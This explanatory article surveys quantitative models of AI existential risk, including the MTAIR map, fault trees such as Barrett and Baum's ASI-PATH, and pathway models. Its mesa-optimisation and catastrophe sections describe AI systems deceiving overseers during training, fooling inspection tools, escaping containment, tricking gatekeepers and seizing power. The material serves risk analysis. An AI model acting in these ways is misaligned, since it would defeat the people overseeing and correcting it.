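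Disputed concepts complicated both the interviews and the model. Two dates for the arrival of superintelligence are estimates of the same well-defined quantity, but "AI will be aligned by default" and "almost no possible AI is aligned" are not. The team still intended to represent both kinds of disagreement as probabilities, along with a measure of each expert's confidence, because decision-makers can't wait for the dispute to end.

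The team also did not know how to summarise the sorts. Existing statistical methods for analysing piles of cards suit simpler tasks, in which people do not add or duplicate cards or argue about what the terms mean. The team had found no way to present the results except a long qualitative discussion, which is hard to turn into a table of probabilities.

Davidmanheim counted readers' feedback on the posts as an informal elicitation. The Alignment Forum's index shows a modest 26 comments on the eight posts, none of them on the introduction or the post about elicitation, though there was more discussion on LessWrong. One LessWrong reader thought the series was underrated and guessed that people lost interest because it was long, dense and mostly a summary of other people's arguments.

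### Limits of the design

The map has no loops, and the team acknowledged that it therefore handles feedback badly. For example, in the hardware module a race raises budgets, which brings HLMI closer. Signs that HLMI is close would presumably intensify the race, but the map can't include an arrow back to the race node. The same problem affects economic growth, which pays for AI research and which AI may in turn accelerate. Splitting these loops into separate nodes for each year would make the diagram far larger and require eliciting many more numbers.

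A less obvious limit is that the model's arrows represent inference, which isn't always causal. The team wanted the model to help people choose between strategies, but what people learn by observing a fact can differ from what happens when they bring it about. Suppose that heavy spending on safety is a sign that a company's systems are dangerous. An arrow from spending to danger would be correct for a forecaster, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to spend, by suggesting that spending makes the systems dangerous. Anyone using the map to make decisions has to check which arrows are causal, because the notation doesn't distinguish them.

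Some nodes may not be cruxes. In the comments, a member of the team wondered whether the date at which the trend in chips ends mattered to anyone's forecast of AGI. The reply was that few people would put it that way, but that the date could matter a lot to someone who expects much slower progress in hardware afterwards. A quantitative model needs such inputs whether or not people argue about them, so it contains much that a map of disagreements could leave out. A team member also conceded that the model was not good at handling approaches that fall between the listed routes, after a reader proposed training AI on recordings of brain activity.

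Anyone with Windows could view the diagrams in the free version of Analytica, but editing the full model required an expensive licence. This restriction matters more here than it would for an ordinary calculator, because a user who thinks the map omits a step has to change its structure rather than type in a different number. Some readers also had trouble getting access to the map. One asked for a link to the expandable version, or at least a readable image, after finding neither in the posts or the summary report.

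The map contained no elicited values when the team published it. A team member said in the comments that the software could already recalculate with users' numbers and that the team had built a dashboard for this, but had not yet started much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation. The 2022 summary report still described an initial implementation that "can incorporate probability estimates".

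In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), members of the project presented a working model that contained experts' numbers and that anyone could run in a web browser. It was a new model of about 150 objects, built on Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument. Its numbers came from reviews of Carlsmith's report that the foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned, not from pile sorts or any elicitation on the 2021 map, which apparently never received a full set of values.

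Unclear concepts also remained a problem. Participants at a workshop on the 2023 model found "advanced capabilities" too vague to estimate. They also noted that researchers disagree about which of transformative AI, AGI and the kind of AI in Carlsmith's argument is the hardest to build, so a forecast for one can't simply be used as a forecast for another.

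## What the MTAIR model says about takeoff, misalignment and loss of control

Even without numbers, the modules of the 2021 map show where the MTAIR team thought each dispute came from. The longest line of inference goes from general beliefs about intelligence, through takeoff, to several kinds of catastrophe.

### Analogies and assumptions about intelligence

People who argue about takeoff often cite the same evidence for opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky regards human evolution as a case in which fairly constant selection for intelligence produced an enormous gain in capability, and he expects AI to jump in a similar way. Christiano denies that evolution is such a case and expects continuous change. The team suspected an unstated belief between the evidence and the forecast, about how hard it is to make a mind slightly more intelligent. The module on analogies tries to state that belief,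 along with some related ones, as four questions for the rest of the model:

- Around the human level, how hard is it to improve intelligence a little further?
- Beyond that level, does each improvement become harder at an exponential rate or faster?
- Is there a practical ceiling on intelligence not far above the human level?
- Does further progress depend mainly on the intelligence already available, or on something else, such as experiments that nobody can speed up?

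The evidence comes from human evolution, the human brain, human culture, machine learning and the longer history of AI. The human genome is small, which suggests that the brain's design is simple and that improvements are easy. The wide range of scientific ability among people who share that design also suggests that improvements are easy. Against this, the economist Robin Hanson argues that if machine learning advanced in leaps, a few breakthrough papers would receive an unusually large share of the citations. If citations are no more concentrated than in other fields, improvements are probably hard.

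Yudkowsky argues that the scientific method, a single insight about organisation, suddenly gave people much more control over nature, so a similar insight might transform an AI. But an AI might already have gained the benefits of good method before it reached human level.

The team used a naive Bayes classifier to combine the evidence. For each claim, a user estimates how likely it is to be true and, separately, how much more likely it would be if improvements were easy than if they were hard. Separating these estimates is useful because a neuroscientist may be confident that the neocortex has a uniform structure, even though nobody is confident about what this implies for AI.

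Suppose a user starts with even odds between an "easy" and a "hard" world and is certain that the neocortex is uniform. If a uniform neocortex is twice as likely in an easy world as in a hard one, the odds of an easy world become 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. If the small genome is also twice as likely in an easy world, the odds become 4 to 1, or 0.8. The classifier is "naive" because it treats the two clues as independent given the difficulty. If both clues reflect a simple brain algorithm, the user has counted much the same evidence twice, and the probability should stay closer to 0.67.

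A reader found another problem in the node on whether machine learning shows easy improvements. Someone who thinks AI still lacks one great insight will call present methods a dead end, which seems to count towards the answer "hard". Yet that person may expect a very fast takeoff once someone finds it. A team member mostly agreed, and pointed out that the takeoff modules deal with missing breakthroughs separately.

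The module also includes the views of people who reject the idea of a scale of intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that all intelligence is specialised for particular situations, so it cannot simply be increased. The team represented this as a practical ceiling, since a quantity that does not exist cannot rise far above the human level. His answer to the fourth question is that progress has to wait for feedback from the environment.

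### When HLMI arrives and what kind it is

The model contains seven routes to HLMI: evolutionary algorithms, deep learning with ordinary advances, hybrids of statistical and symbolic methods, designs based on cognitive science, whole-brain emulation, designs that borrow low-level brain processes, and a catch-all for other methods. Each route succeeds when both its hardware and its software are ready.

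For the hardware, the team used five rough estimates of the computation needed, four of them from a report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The estimates range from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood to the computation involved in evolution from the first neurons to humans. For the software, an important crux is the "hard paths hypothesis", that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence.

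A user can express quite different views of deep learning with these nodes. Someone who expects deep learning to reach HLMI soon after computers match the brain would put most weight on the human-lifetime estimate and reject the hard paths hypothesis. Someone who thinks deep learning can never reach HLMI can either accept the hypothesis and doubt that anyone will assemble the right training data, or put the weight on the evolution estimate and add that evolution was extraordinarily lucky.

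The team also planned to estimate the date without considering any particular route. If researchers have pursued HLMI for Y years without success, the chance of success in the next year is

P = 1 / (Y + m),

where m depends on how long comparable projects took. As an illustration, the team took nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer, which makes two successes in about 88 years of serious effort, or 2.3 per cent a year. At that rate a project takes about 44 years, so m is 44. If the pursuit of HLMI began in 1956, the chance for 2022 was 1/(66 + 44), or 0.9 per cent. A different reference class, consisting of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, gave about 0.3 per cent. A further method extrapolates from automation and from progress in the subfields of AI, and the model takes a weighted combination of all the methods.

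### Four questions about takeoff

"Fast takeoff" can mean several things, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates them into four outputs:

- Intelligence explosion: does AI accelerate its own improvement so much that progress becomes nearly vertical over a wide range?
- Discontinuity without self-improvement: do capabilities jump just before or after HLMI for some reason other than that feedback loop?
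- Takeoff speed: how fast does the world economy grow once HLMI is a mature technology?
- Distribution: do many systems have comparable power, or only one or a few?

The team summarised the public views of three debaters, and of an imagined sceptic, as follows.

| | Intelligence explosion | Discontinuity | Economic growth | HLMI is distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant intermediate doublings | No |
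| Christiano | Yes | No | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete intermediate doublings of about a year | Yes |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks to months | Yes |
| Sceptic | No | No | Takes years or longer to double | Yes |

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the economy doubled in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, its size would in theory become infinite within two years, though physical limits would prevent this.

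An intelligence explosion can happen through software if HLMI exists and three conditions hold: improvements do not become drastically harder, there is no low ceiling on intelligence, and progress depends on intelligence rather than on slow physical processes. A more intelligent AI then does better AI research, which produces a still more intelligent AI.

It can also happen through hardware, even if no single system becomes more intelligent. HLMI systems design better chips, the chips run more HLMI systems, and those design more chips. This requires that hardware research speed up as the number of researchers grows, and that hardware have plenty of room to improve. Answering no therefore means rejecting both the software and hardware routes. The team also noted, but did not model, the possibility that software and hardware improvements sustain each other even though neither could explode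 alone.

Whether there is a discontinuity depends on what developers still lack just before HLMI. If they lack hardware, it depends on whether a system with slightly too little computation is much less capable than one with enough. If they lack software, the last step could produce a jump in two ways. It might supply a "missing gear", without which the rest of the system is of little use. For example, a brain emulation that is 99 per cent complete presumably has far less than 99 per cent of a brain's abilities. Or there might be so few breakthroughs left that each makes up a large part of the remaining progress.

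To define "few", the team counted three major paradigms in the history of AI and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. It classed up to two more paradigms and nine more breakthroughs as few, and three to nine paradigms and ten to a hundred breakthroughs as an intermediate number. The team said it had not settled what counts as a breakthrough, and for simplicity it assumed that all breakthroughs are about the same size.

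Spare hardware can make a jump larger, because people can immediately copy the first HLMI many times or run it faster. The team did not think spare hardware could cause a jump by itself, because systems that improved gradually would use it up gradually.

For takeoff speed, the team assumed that economic growth would become roughly hyperbolic with an intelligence explosion and settle at a new exponential rate without one. Extrapolating that new rate only from the speed-ups that came with the agricultural and industrial revolutions gives an economy that doubles every few days or weeks. The model adjusts this figure for how hard improvements are and whether there is a ceiling, and the resulting estimates span several orders of magnitude.

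Whether AI capability is concentrated in one project or distributed across many depends partly on technical factors. If there is a jump in capability, one project will probably reach it before the others. High fixed costs also keep competitors out, and large gains from extra hardware let a leader reinvest its profits and extend its lead. But if AI systems can easily trade code and knowledge, the leader's advantages will spread. The other factors are social: whether imitation is easier than invention, whether projects keep their discoveries secret, and whether leaders eliminate or absorb those behind them. Fast growth tends to favour the leader on all of these, but every project might accelerate equally.

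### How the debaters reach their answers

The table lists answers without reasons, but the model's arrows limit which earlier beliefs could have led to each row of answers. Yudkowsky's answers follow if AI is easy to improve around the human level and does not become drastically harder to improve after that. Few breakthroughs then remain, the last one causes a jump in capability, and the project that makes that breakthrough can get far ahead of the others in the intelligence explosion that follows.

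Christiano finds it implausible that a few key insights will suddenly fall into place. The MTAIR team represented this as a belief that improvements are hard around the human level, which makes a jump in capability unlikely and means competing projects could stay close together. An intelligence explosion remains possible, because it depends on how the difficulty grows beyond the human level. Christiano and Yudkowsky can therefore agree about the explosion while disagreeing about the jump and about who ends up with power.

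Hanson's view that there will be no intelligence explosion requires obstacles on both the software and hardware routes to one, and several combinations of obstacles would be enough. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that a human-level AI needs a lot of accumulated content as well as the right architecture. One reader of the MTAIR posts took him to mean that many small projects would build it by trading modules and ideas. That would make a sudden jump unlikely and favour an outcome in which capability is spread across many projects. In Hanson's scenario, the economy still grows extremely fast, at a rate not far from the one the team derived from past revolutions.

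The sceptic gives the same answers as Hanson except on economic growth. A low ceiling, or progress that has to wait for slow experiments, would rule out a software explosion for both. To get from Hanson's weeks or months to the sceptic's years, a user would have to give the earlier revolutions less weight, or think that further improvements are hard enough to outweigh them.

Christiano, Hanson and the sceptic would give the same answer to a survey that asked only about a sudden jump, although they expect very different futures. If the survey asked only about an intelligence explosion, Christiano would give the same answer as Yudkowsky.

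The model's table distinguishes Yudkowsky's view of takeoff from Christiano's, but its rule for takeoff speed makes that distinction hard to reproduce. The rule turns every explosion into hyperbolic growth, which fits both views. Yudkowsky and Christiano differ over whether the economy completes some ordinary doublings first. That presumably depends on whether there is a jump, but the team did not list the jump among the inputs to takeoff speed.

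A more basic difficulty is that the model treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one quantity. The team imagined scaling up a language model so that its accuracy on a test rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, exactly as the trend predicts, while it goes from planning a day ahead to planning a year ahead. The larger system can run a company, but the smaller one can do little more than write news articles. Two people who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about whether progress had been discontinuous. The team also thought that slow politics and regulation might hold back the economy even while AI accelerated, and that the model needed more detail on this.

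### When training produces a system that deceives

The module on mesa-optimisation follows *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which analyses what happens when a trained system is itself an optimiser. The MTAIR team considered responses and alternatives to the paper but did not model them explicitly, so a reader who rejects the paper's framework can only lower the probabilities within it.

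*Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization* illustrates the danger with a system that learns to solve mazes. In training, all the doors are red, including the exit, and the system learns to find the next red door. In a maze with a differently coloured exit it still searches efficiently, but for the wrong thing. In HLMI, a failure of this kind requires all of the following:

1. The HLMI contains a mesa-optimiser.
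2. The mesa-optimiser is "pseudo-aligned", so it behaves well in training but its goal goes wrong in other settings.
3. This pseudo-alignment is not safe enough to leave the system corrigible.
4. People fail to stop its deployment.

A mesa-optimiser can appear only if a training process optimises a separate, learned algorithm. Deep learning and artificial evolution do this, but brain emulation does not. The main argument that one will appear is that systems that search for solutions cope better with new situations than finely tuned heuristics do. A generic training task, such as predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, would therefore favour systems that search. This argument fails if AI will learn each subject so efficiently that a collection of specialised algorithms is enough. The training method's inductive biases also matter, though researchers disagree about how much.

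The model adds evidence from machine learning, from firms within economies and from humans as products of natural selection, again using a naive Bayes classifier. The machine-learning evidence was inconclusive at the time. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples, but it was unclear whether it met the definition of a mesa-optimiser.

The team kept the node for pseudo-alignment simple because it had found little debate about how likely it is. There are many more ways to do well in training than to have the intended goal. There is more dispute about whether pseudo-alignment is dangerous. If corrigibility has the broad basin of attraction that Christiano describes, a slightly misaligned system may become safer before it does serious harm. Its goal might also be odd but harmless. But training may favour simple and unbounded goals, which are more dangerous.

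The greatest danger is deception, which the post explains by comparing the AI to an employee in a trial period. An employee who works hard because he values hard work for its own sake has internalised the goal. Another works hard because he understands that the company wants him to, which the post calls modelling. If all he wants is the salary, he is deceptive and will slack off once he has the job. If he wants to be whatever the company considers a perfect employee, but is unsure what that is, he is corrigible and will keep learning and accept correction.

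Deception therefore requires the system to model the intended goal. This is more likely when the training data contain a lot of information about that goal, because referring to the information may be easier than building the goal into itself. A deceptive system must also care about what happens after the current round of training and understand enough about training to expect the threat of correction to end.

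For a system that uses modelling, the post compares deception with corrigibility in three respects: how many ways a system can be deceptive or corrigible, how easily training finds each, and how well each survives further training. There are more ways to be deceptive, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to deceive, while a corrigible system needs an accurate pointer to the right goal. The other two comparisons are less certain. If the three ratios of deception to corrigibility were 5 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, multiplying them would give odds of 5 to 1 in favour of deception, or a probability of 0.83.

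Several kinds of research could lower that probability. Researchers working on "myopic" systems are trying to produce AI that pursues only its present task and so has nothing to gain by waiting. Work on robust objectives could make internalisation more likely or guide training away from deception. Transparency tools, which let people inspect how a system works, could help guide training away from deception too.

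Transparency tools could also help at the last step, where overseers can stop deployment only if they know the system is unsafe and manage to coordinate. Deception is a problem here too, because the system hides the evidence they need. The team also allowed for the possibility that transparency tools make things worse, because a deceptive system might exploit the tools' weaknesses and give its overseers false confidence.

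### Where safety research enters

The research agendas affect the chances of aligning HLMI ahead of time and of correcting it later. People could also avoid misaligned HLMI by never building HLMI at all, but the team had not modelled a coordinated decision not to build it.

Christiano's agenda, iterated distillation and amplification, contributes to correction. The idea is that a person working with several AI assistants can do more than any one of them, so people train a new assistant to match the whole team and then repeat the process. The model counts the research as successful only if it meets three requirements:

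- It must be ready before HLMI arrives.
- The resulting systems must be competitive, meaning affordable to train and run and able to reach any level of capability.
- Every system that does as well as possible on the training objective must at least be trying to do what its overseer intends.

If the agenda succeeds, HLMI is more likely to be corrigible. A recognised warning that HLMI is close might speed up the research, so the model includes a node for extra time. But the team wasn't sure how to estimate when any agenda would finish. It also noted that this agenda seemed to address the choice of training objective, but not necessarily whether the trained system adopts it.

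In the MTAIR model, MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs, which seeks a theoretical understanding of how an ideal agent should reason, contributes to alignment ahead of time. When the MTAIR team tried to map the debate over the value of this work, it found that people disagreed about what the central dispute was. The team published three possible accounts of it, but the discussion that followed produced no consensus. The map instead uses a simpler set of nodes for whether the research is possible, how hard it is, and whether it will finish in time.

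Transparency research fits neither place well, since several other agendas depend on it. The team put it mainly in the mesa-optimisation module and listed cruxes it had not yet added to the model: whether transparency tools will still work on much larger systems, whether they will transfer to whatever kind of system HLMI turns out to be, and whether a system can learn to fool them.

The team considered this the least finished part of the map and had no good way to represent research that falls short of its aim but produces useful insights. The structure still shows how beliefs about takeoff can change the value of a research agenda. Rapid progress after HLMI leaves people little time to notice and repair faults, so it reduces the value of research that relies on doing so more than the value of research that aligns the system in advance.

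### The routes to catastrophe

The last modules cover states from which an existential catastrophe is very likely, but not the details of the catastrophe. The model includes one route to such states through a decisive strategic advantage and three gradual routes that don't involve one.

An advantage of this kind can arise if the first HLMI project dominates the world before it has competitors, if one project later overtakes its competitors, or if several systems form a coalition. Each route also requires that governments, laws, institutions and rival AI systems fail to prevent it.

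Nobody knows how large a lead would be enough. For a cautious estimate, the team considered a project that grows to more than half of the world economy without seizing anything or attacking anyone. If it starts at 1 per cent and the rest of the economy stands still, it has to grow about 99-fold, which takes a little under seven doublings. A one-year lead is ample if the project doubles every month, because it then needs less than seven months, but far too short if it doubles every year and needs nearly seven years. Hanson and the sceptic would therefore reach different conclusions here, even though they agree that HLMI will be distributed.

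A much smaller lead might also suffice. The team pointed out that Hitler gained control of Germany mainly by manipulating its politics, without first owning half its economy. An AI that could manipulate people as well as he did might not need to outgrow its rivals. The model therefore allows a very wide range for the required lead.

For a catastrophe to occur, a project that can gain such an advantage must also pursue it. The AI might do so because it seeks influence or because the people in charge direct it to. Influence-seeking is more likely if HLMI is an agent, if almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to acquire resources and protect itself (the "instrumental convergence" thesis), or if the system is already deceptive. The catastrophe then follows if the project is misaligned. The people can be misaligned as well as the AI, so "Catastrophically misaligned HLMI" includes some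 deliberate misuse despite its name.

In all the gradual routes, nobody gains a decisive advantage. In a slow-rolling catastrophe, many AI systems pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want and steer civilisation irreversibly off course. In a correlated automation failure, many misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from humans. Both scenarios come from Christiano. In "extreme Moloch", AI does what its users want, but competition between individuals or groups destroys most of what they value.

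| Route | Decisive advantage | Technically misaligned HLMI | Influence-seeking AI | Society depends on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophically misaligned HLMI | Required | Required, unless the people are misaligned | Required, unless people direct the AI to dominate | Not required |
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | Absent | Required | Not required | Probably required |
| Correlated automation failure | Absent | Required | Required | Probably required |
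| Extreme Moloch | Absent | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Dependence matters because people who could manage without the AI might switch it off or recover after a collapse. A slow-rolling catastrophe also requires the substitute goals to differ enough from what people want, and extreme Moloch requires competition severe enough to destroy most of what matters.

The team thought these categories were too sharply divided. The model omits the possibility that humanity loses control and later regains it. It also omits worlds where some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not, which seems a serious gap for scenarios with many competing systems.

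### Claims that affect several routes

Technical misalignment contributes to three of the four routes, so the claims behind it matter whether or not one actor gets far ahead. Deception is especially important among them because it makes overseers less likely to stop a dangerous system before deployment or to catch its misbehaviour afterwards. It also makes influence-seeking more likely, which contributes to both a seizure of power by one project and a correlated automation failure. Whether HLMI is an agent has similarly wide effects.

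The difficulty of improving intelligence affects even more of the map, including when HLMI arrives, whether there is a jump, whether there is an intelligence explosion and how concentrated the technology becomes. But some of its effects on the final risk oppose each other. If improvements are easy, growth is faster and one project is more likely to gain a decisive advantage, which makes the gradual routes less likely. Faster growth also makes society more dependent on AI, which makes two of those routes more likely if no project gains that advantage.

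The distribution of power mostly moves probability from one route to catastrophe to another. In an example that leaves out misuse and extreme Moloch, misaligned HLMI has a probability of 0.5, and it causes a catastrophe with probability 0.9 if someone gains a decisive advantage and 0.6 if nobody does. If the probability of a decisive advantage is 0.2, the total risk is 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or 0.33. Raising that probability to 0.8 increases the risk only to 0.42, although it changes which catastrophe is most likely. Keeping it at 0.2 and lowering the probability of misalignment to 0.1 reduces the risk to 0.066. With these numbers, two people who disagree about whether power will be concentrated may want very different policies and still give similar estimates of the risk, while a disagreement about the probability of misalignment will change their estimates proportionally.

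## Fault trees and pathway models from risk analysis

The AND and OR squares in the MTAIR diagrams are also the building blocks of an older engineering method, fault tree analysis. An analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works out which combinations of earlier events could cause it. The analyst then repeats this for each of those events, stopping at events simple enough to estimate.

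The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large application in 1975, a study of accidents at nuclear power stations. Critics attacked the study, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, according to the 2026 LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 happened in much this way. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives a similar reason for using the method: several likely and almost harmless events can combine into a disaster.

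### The arithmetic of AND and OR

Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the events below it happen. Under an OR gate, one of them is enough. If the lower events A and B are independent, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)).

The second formula works by calculating the chance that neither event happens and subtracting it from one.

Suppose a company has built an AI system with a dangerous fault, and the top event is that the system gets out into the world. This can happen if the company releases it by mistake or if somebody steals it. A mistaken release requires both the company's own tests and an outside reviewer to miss the fault. If each has a 0.1 chance of missing it, the AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If the chance of theft is 0.02, the OR gate gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.03.

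Now suppose the company and the reviewer use the same inspection tool, and there is a 0.05 chance that the AI has learned to fool it. If it has, both miss the fault. If it hasn't, each independently has about a 0.053 chance of missing the fault, so each still has a 0.1 chance of missing it overall. The chance that both miss it is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053, or about 0.053. That is more than five times the earlier figure, although neither check has become less reliable on its own. The probability of the top event rises from 0.03 to 0.07.

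Under an OR gate, a shared cause lowers the total instead, as it did for the two routes to HLMI that needed the same hardware. An analyst can avoid both errors by drawing the shared cause as a separate event. According to the UK's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), analysts can use a fault tree to find common elements in different branches, even if the tree has no numbers.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

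In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, Barrett and Baum (2016) applied the method to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The top event in their model, ASI-PATH, is a major global catastrophe caused by an ASI. They did not define "major", but they assumed for the model that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe.

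Two things must happen together. The ASI must gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it must then act unsafely. Each of these has three necessary conditions. For the ASI to gain the advantage:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
2. People create a "seed AI" able to begin that process.
3. Containment fails, so that nothing keeps the AI from gaining the advantage.

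For it to act unsafely:

4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

At this level the model is a chain, like Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument. Lower levels include alternatives. For example, the seed AI could have a new design or be an emulation of a human brain. An emulation would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the result, so an AND gate joins those three steps.

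Barrett and Baum added five interventions to the tree as decision nodes, which represent choices people can make. An arrow from a decision node is therefore a claim about what would happen if people acted, whereas an ordinary MTAIR arrow doesn't have to be.

| Intervention | Where it acts | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Creation of a seed AI, and creation of an ASI without containment | They may miss secret or foreign projects |
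| Encouraging safety research | Every way in which attempts at safe goals can fail | Supporters must know which research reduces the risk |
| Enhancing human abilities | Limits on a gradual takeoff | Enhanced humans might build an unsafe ASI |
| Confinement built into the AI | Escape from containment | The AI might trick or persuade its gatekeepers |
| Enforcement by other AIs | Escape from containment | The enforcers must be able and motivated to stop it |

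Barrett and Baum drew a separate arrow from an intervention to each lowest node because the intervention may work better in one part of the tree than another. The part of the tree on safe goals has three types of attempt, five ways for each to fail and two periods in which the failure can occur, so there are thirty effects of encouraging safety research to estimate.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They were also unsure whether one of the gates should be AND or OR. It joined four kinds of safety measure that people might build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, and anything else. If any one of these is sufficient for safety, safety fails only when all four fail, and the gate is AND. If all four are necessary, a single failure is enough, and the gate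 is OR. Barrett and Baum marked the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested that a modeller could give each version a probability.

Uncertainty about whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate can matter more than the probabilities assigned to each measure. If four measures each have an independent 0.3 chance of failing, the overall probability of failure is 0.008 with an AND gate and 0.76 with an OR gate. Two people could therefore agree on how reliable every measure is and still differ almost a hundredfold in their estimates of the overall risk.

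The explanation of condition 3 has a similar ambiguity. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the containment of the finished ASI fails, but then restate this as the AI both taking off and escaping containment. If each failure has a probability of 0.5, the first version gives a 0.75 probability that containment fails, and the second gives 0.25. The second fits their definition of containment better, since either barrier would keep the ASI from gaining an advantage.

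### Bostrom and Goertzel on the tree

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the six conditions to analyse a published dispute between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had criticised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It placed the dispute at conditions 3, 4 and 5.

Condition 3 depends partly on whether people can detect an AI's bad values early. Bostrom warns of a treacherous turn, in which an AI hides its values until people can no longer reprogram it. Goertzel replies that lies quickly become too complicated for an AI of middling intelligence to maintain. He expects such an AI to misbehave openly before it learns which behaviour people dislike and how to fake good behaviour. Baum and colleagues named this possibility the "sordid stumble".

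On condition 4, Bostrom argues that human values are so complex that it is easier to build an AI with a trivial goal, such as calculating the digits of pi. Goertzel accepts that values are harder to learn than most concepts, but points out that AI systems keep getting better at learning complex things.

On condition 5, Bostrom expects an AI to protect its present goals, because it would be less likely to achieve them if they changed. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same universal values, though he admits that modern humans might find some versions of those values abhorrent. Convergence could therefore also worsen the values of an AI that started with good ones, but condition 5 covers only changes for the better.

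Baum and colleagues chose numbers to represent each man's position and weighted each position by how plausible they themselves found it. The weights in each row add up to 1.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4. Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5. The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

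Conditions 1, 2 and 6 are not part of the dispute, so the paper sets their probabilities to 1. Multiplying down the columns gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.51 for Bostrom and 0.10 for Goertzel. Averaging their estimates for each condition before multiplying gives 0.25 with the weights in the table and 0.26 with equal weights. Averaging their final results instead would give 0.31, so here too it matters whether one averages before or after multiplying.

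Replacing Goertzel's numbers with Bostrom's one at a time shows where the difference comes from. Goertzel's 0.10 rises to 0.12 with Bostrom's number for containment, 0.19 with his number for the AI's own goals, and 0.225 with his number for human failure. On these figures, the dispute over the treacherous turn, the best known of the three, matters least. That result depends on a choice by Baum and colleagues, who allowed a difference of only 0.1 for containment because they reasoned that detecting bad values is just one part of it, alongside factors such as the speed of takeoff.

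The numbers are illustrative. Baum and colleagues, not Bostrom or Goertzel, made the estimates, and say they did so "with little effort". Baum and colleagues thought the creation of a seed AI was far from certain, so setting the probability of condition 2 to 1 probably makes every total too high, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Bostrom and Goertzel might also both be wrong. The low weight on the treacherous turn rested partly on the AI of 2017, which could recognise faces but was far from able to outwit people with lies.

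The tree is more informative about a practical disagreement. Bostrom has proposed isolating the scientists of a single international ASI project from the world, while Goertzel thinks an AI will turn out better if it has plenty of contact with people. Baum and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between two conditions. Strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may deprive the AI of the experience it needs to learn human values. For example, if confinement lowered Goertzel's number for condition 3 from 0.5 to 0.4 but raised his number for condition 4 from 0.4 to 0.6, the total risk would rise from 0.10 to 0.12. Confinement reduces the total risk only if it lowers the first number by a larger factor than it raises the second. Baum and colleagues did not estimate either effect, but they suggested that putting a large record of human decisions and ethical thinking inside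 the confinement might make up for some of the lost experience.

### Following a pathway forwards

A fault tree works backwards from a harm, whereas a pathway model starts with a hazard and works forwards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) models six risks this way: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. A flowchart for each risk shows the steps from hazard to event to consequence.

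In the pathway for sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI. It creates biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin took this scenario from a work of fiction. He observes that people who worry about sudden loss of control seldom describe concrete steps, because they argue that catastrophe is the default result once a superintelligence exists. In the gradual pathway, the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks. It displaces human workers until people lose their autonomy and cannot afford to meet their basic needs.

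Most of the precautions come at different points in the two pathways. In the sudden case, Chin puts them near the start, for example by halting development as AI approaches dangerous levels of automated research. Acting that early is difficult in the gradual case because people want capable AI, so most of the precautions have to come later, in how society adopts AI and whether it provides for people who lose their jobs. Someone who expects gradual disempowerment could therefore agree with every step of the sudden pathway and still think its precautions come at the wrong point.

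The format suits some risks better than others. For geopolitical conflict, Chin could say only that the event "could be triggered by any event". He also gives just one scenario for each risk and no probabilities, so readers can't tell from the pathways which risk is greatest or how much a precaution would reduce it.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "risk pathway modeling" and has assessors trace pathways both forwards from an AI system's features and backwards from possible harms. The assessors then place each risk in a band instead of giving it an exact probability.

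*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Experts estimate how access to a more capable AI would change each factor. The research group SaferAI used this method to build nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

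### Disagreement about the structure

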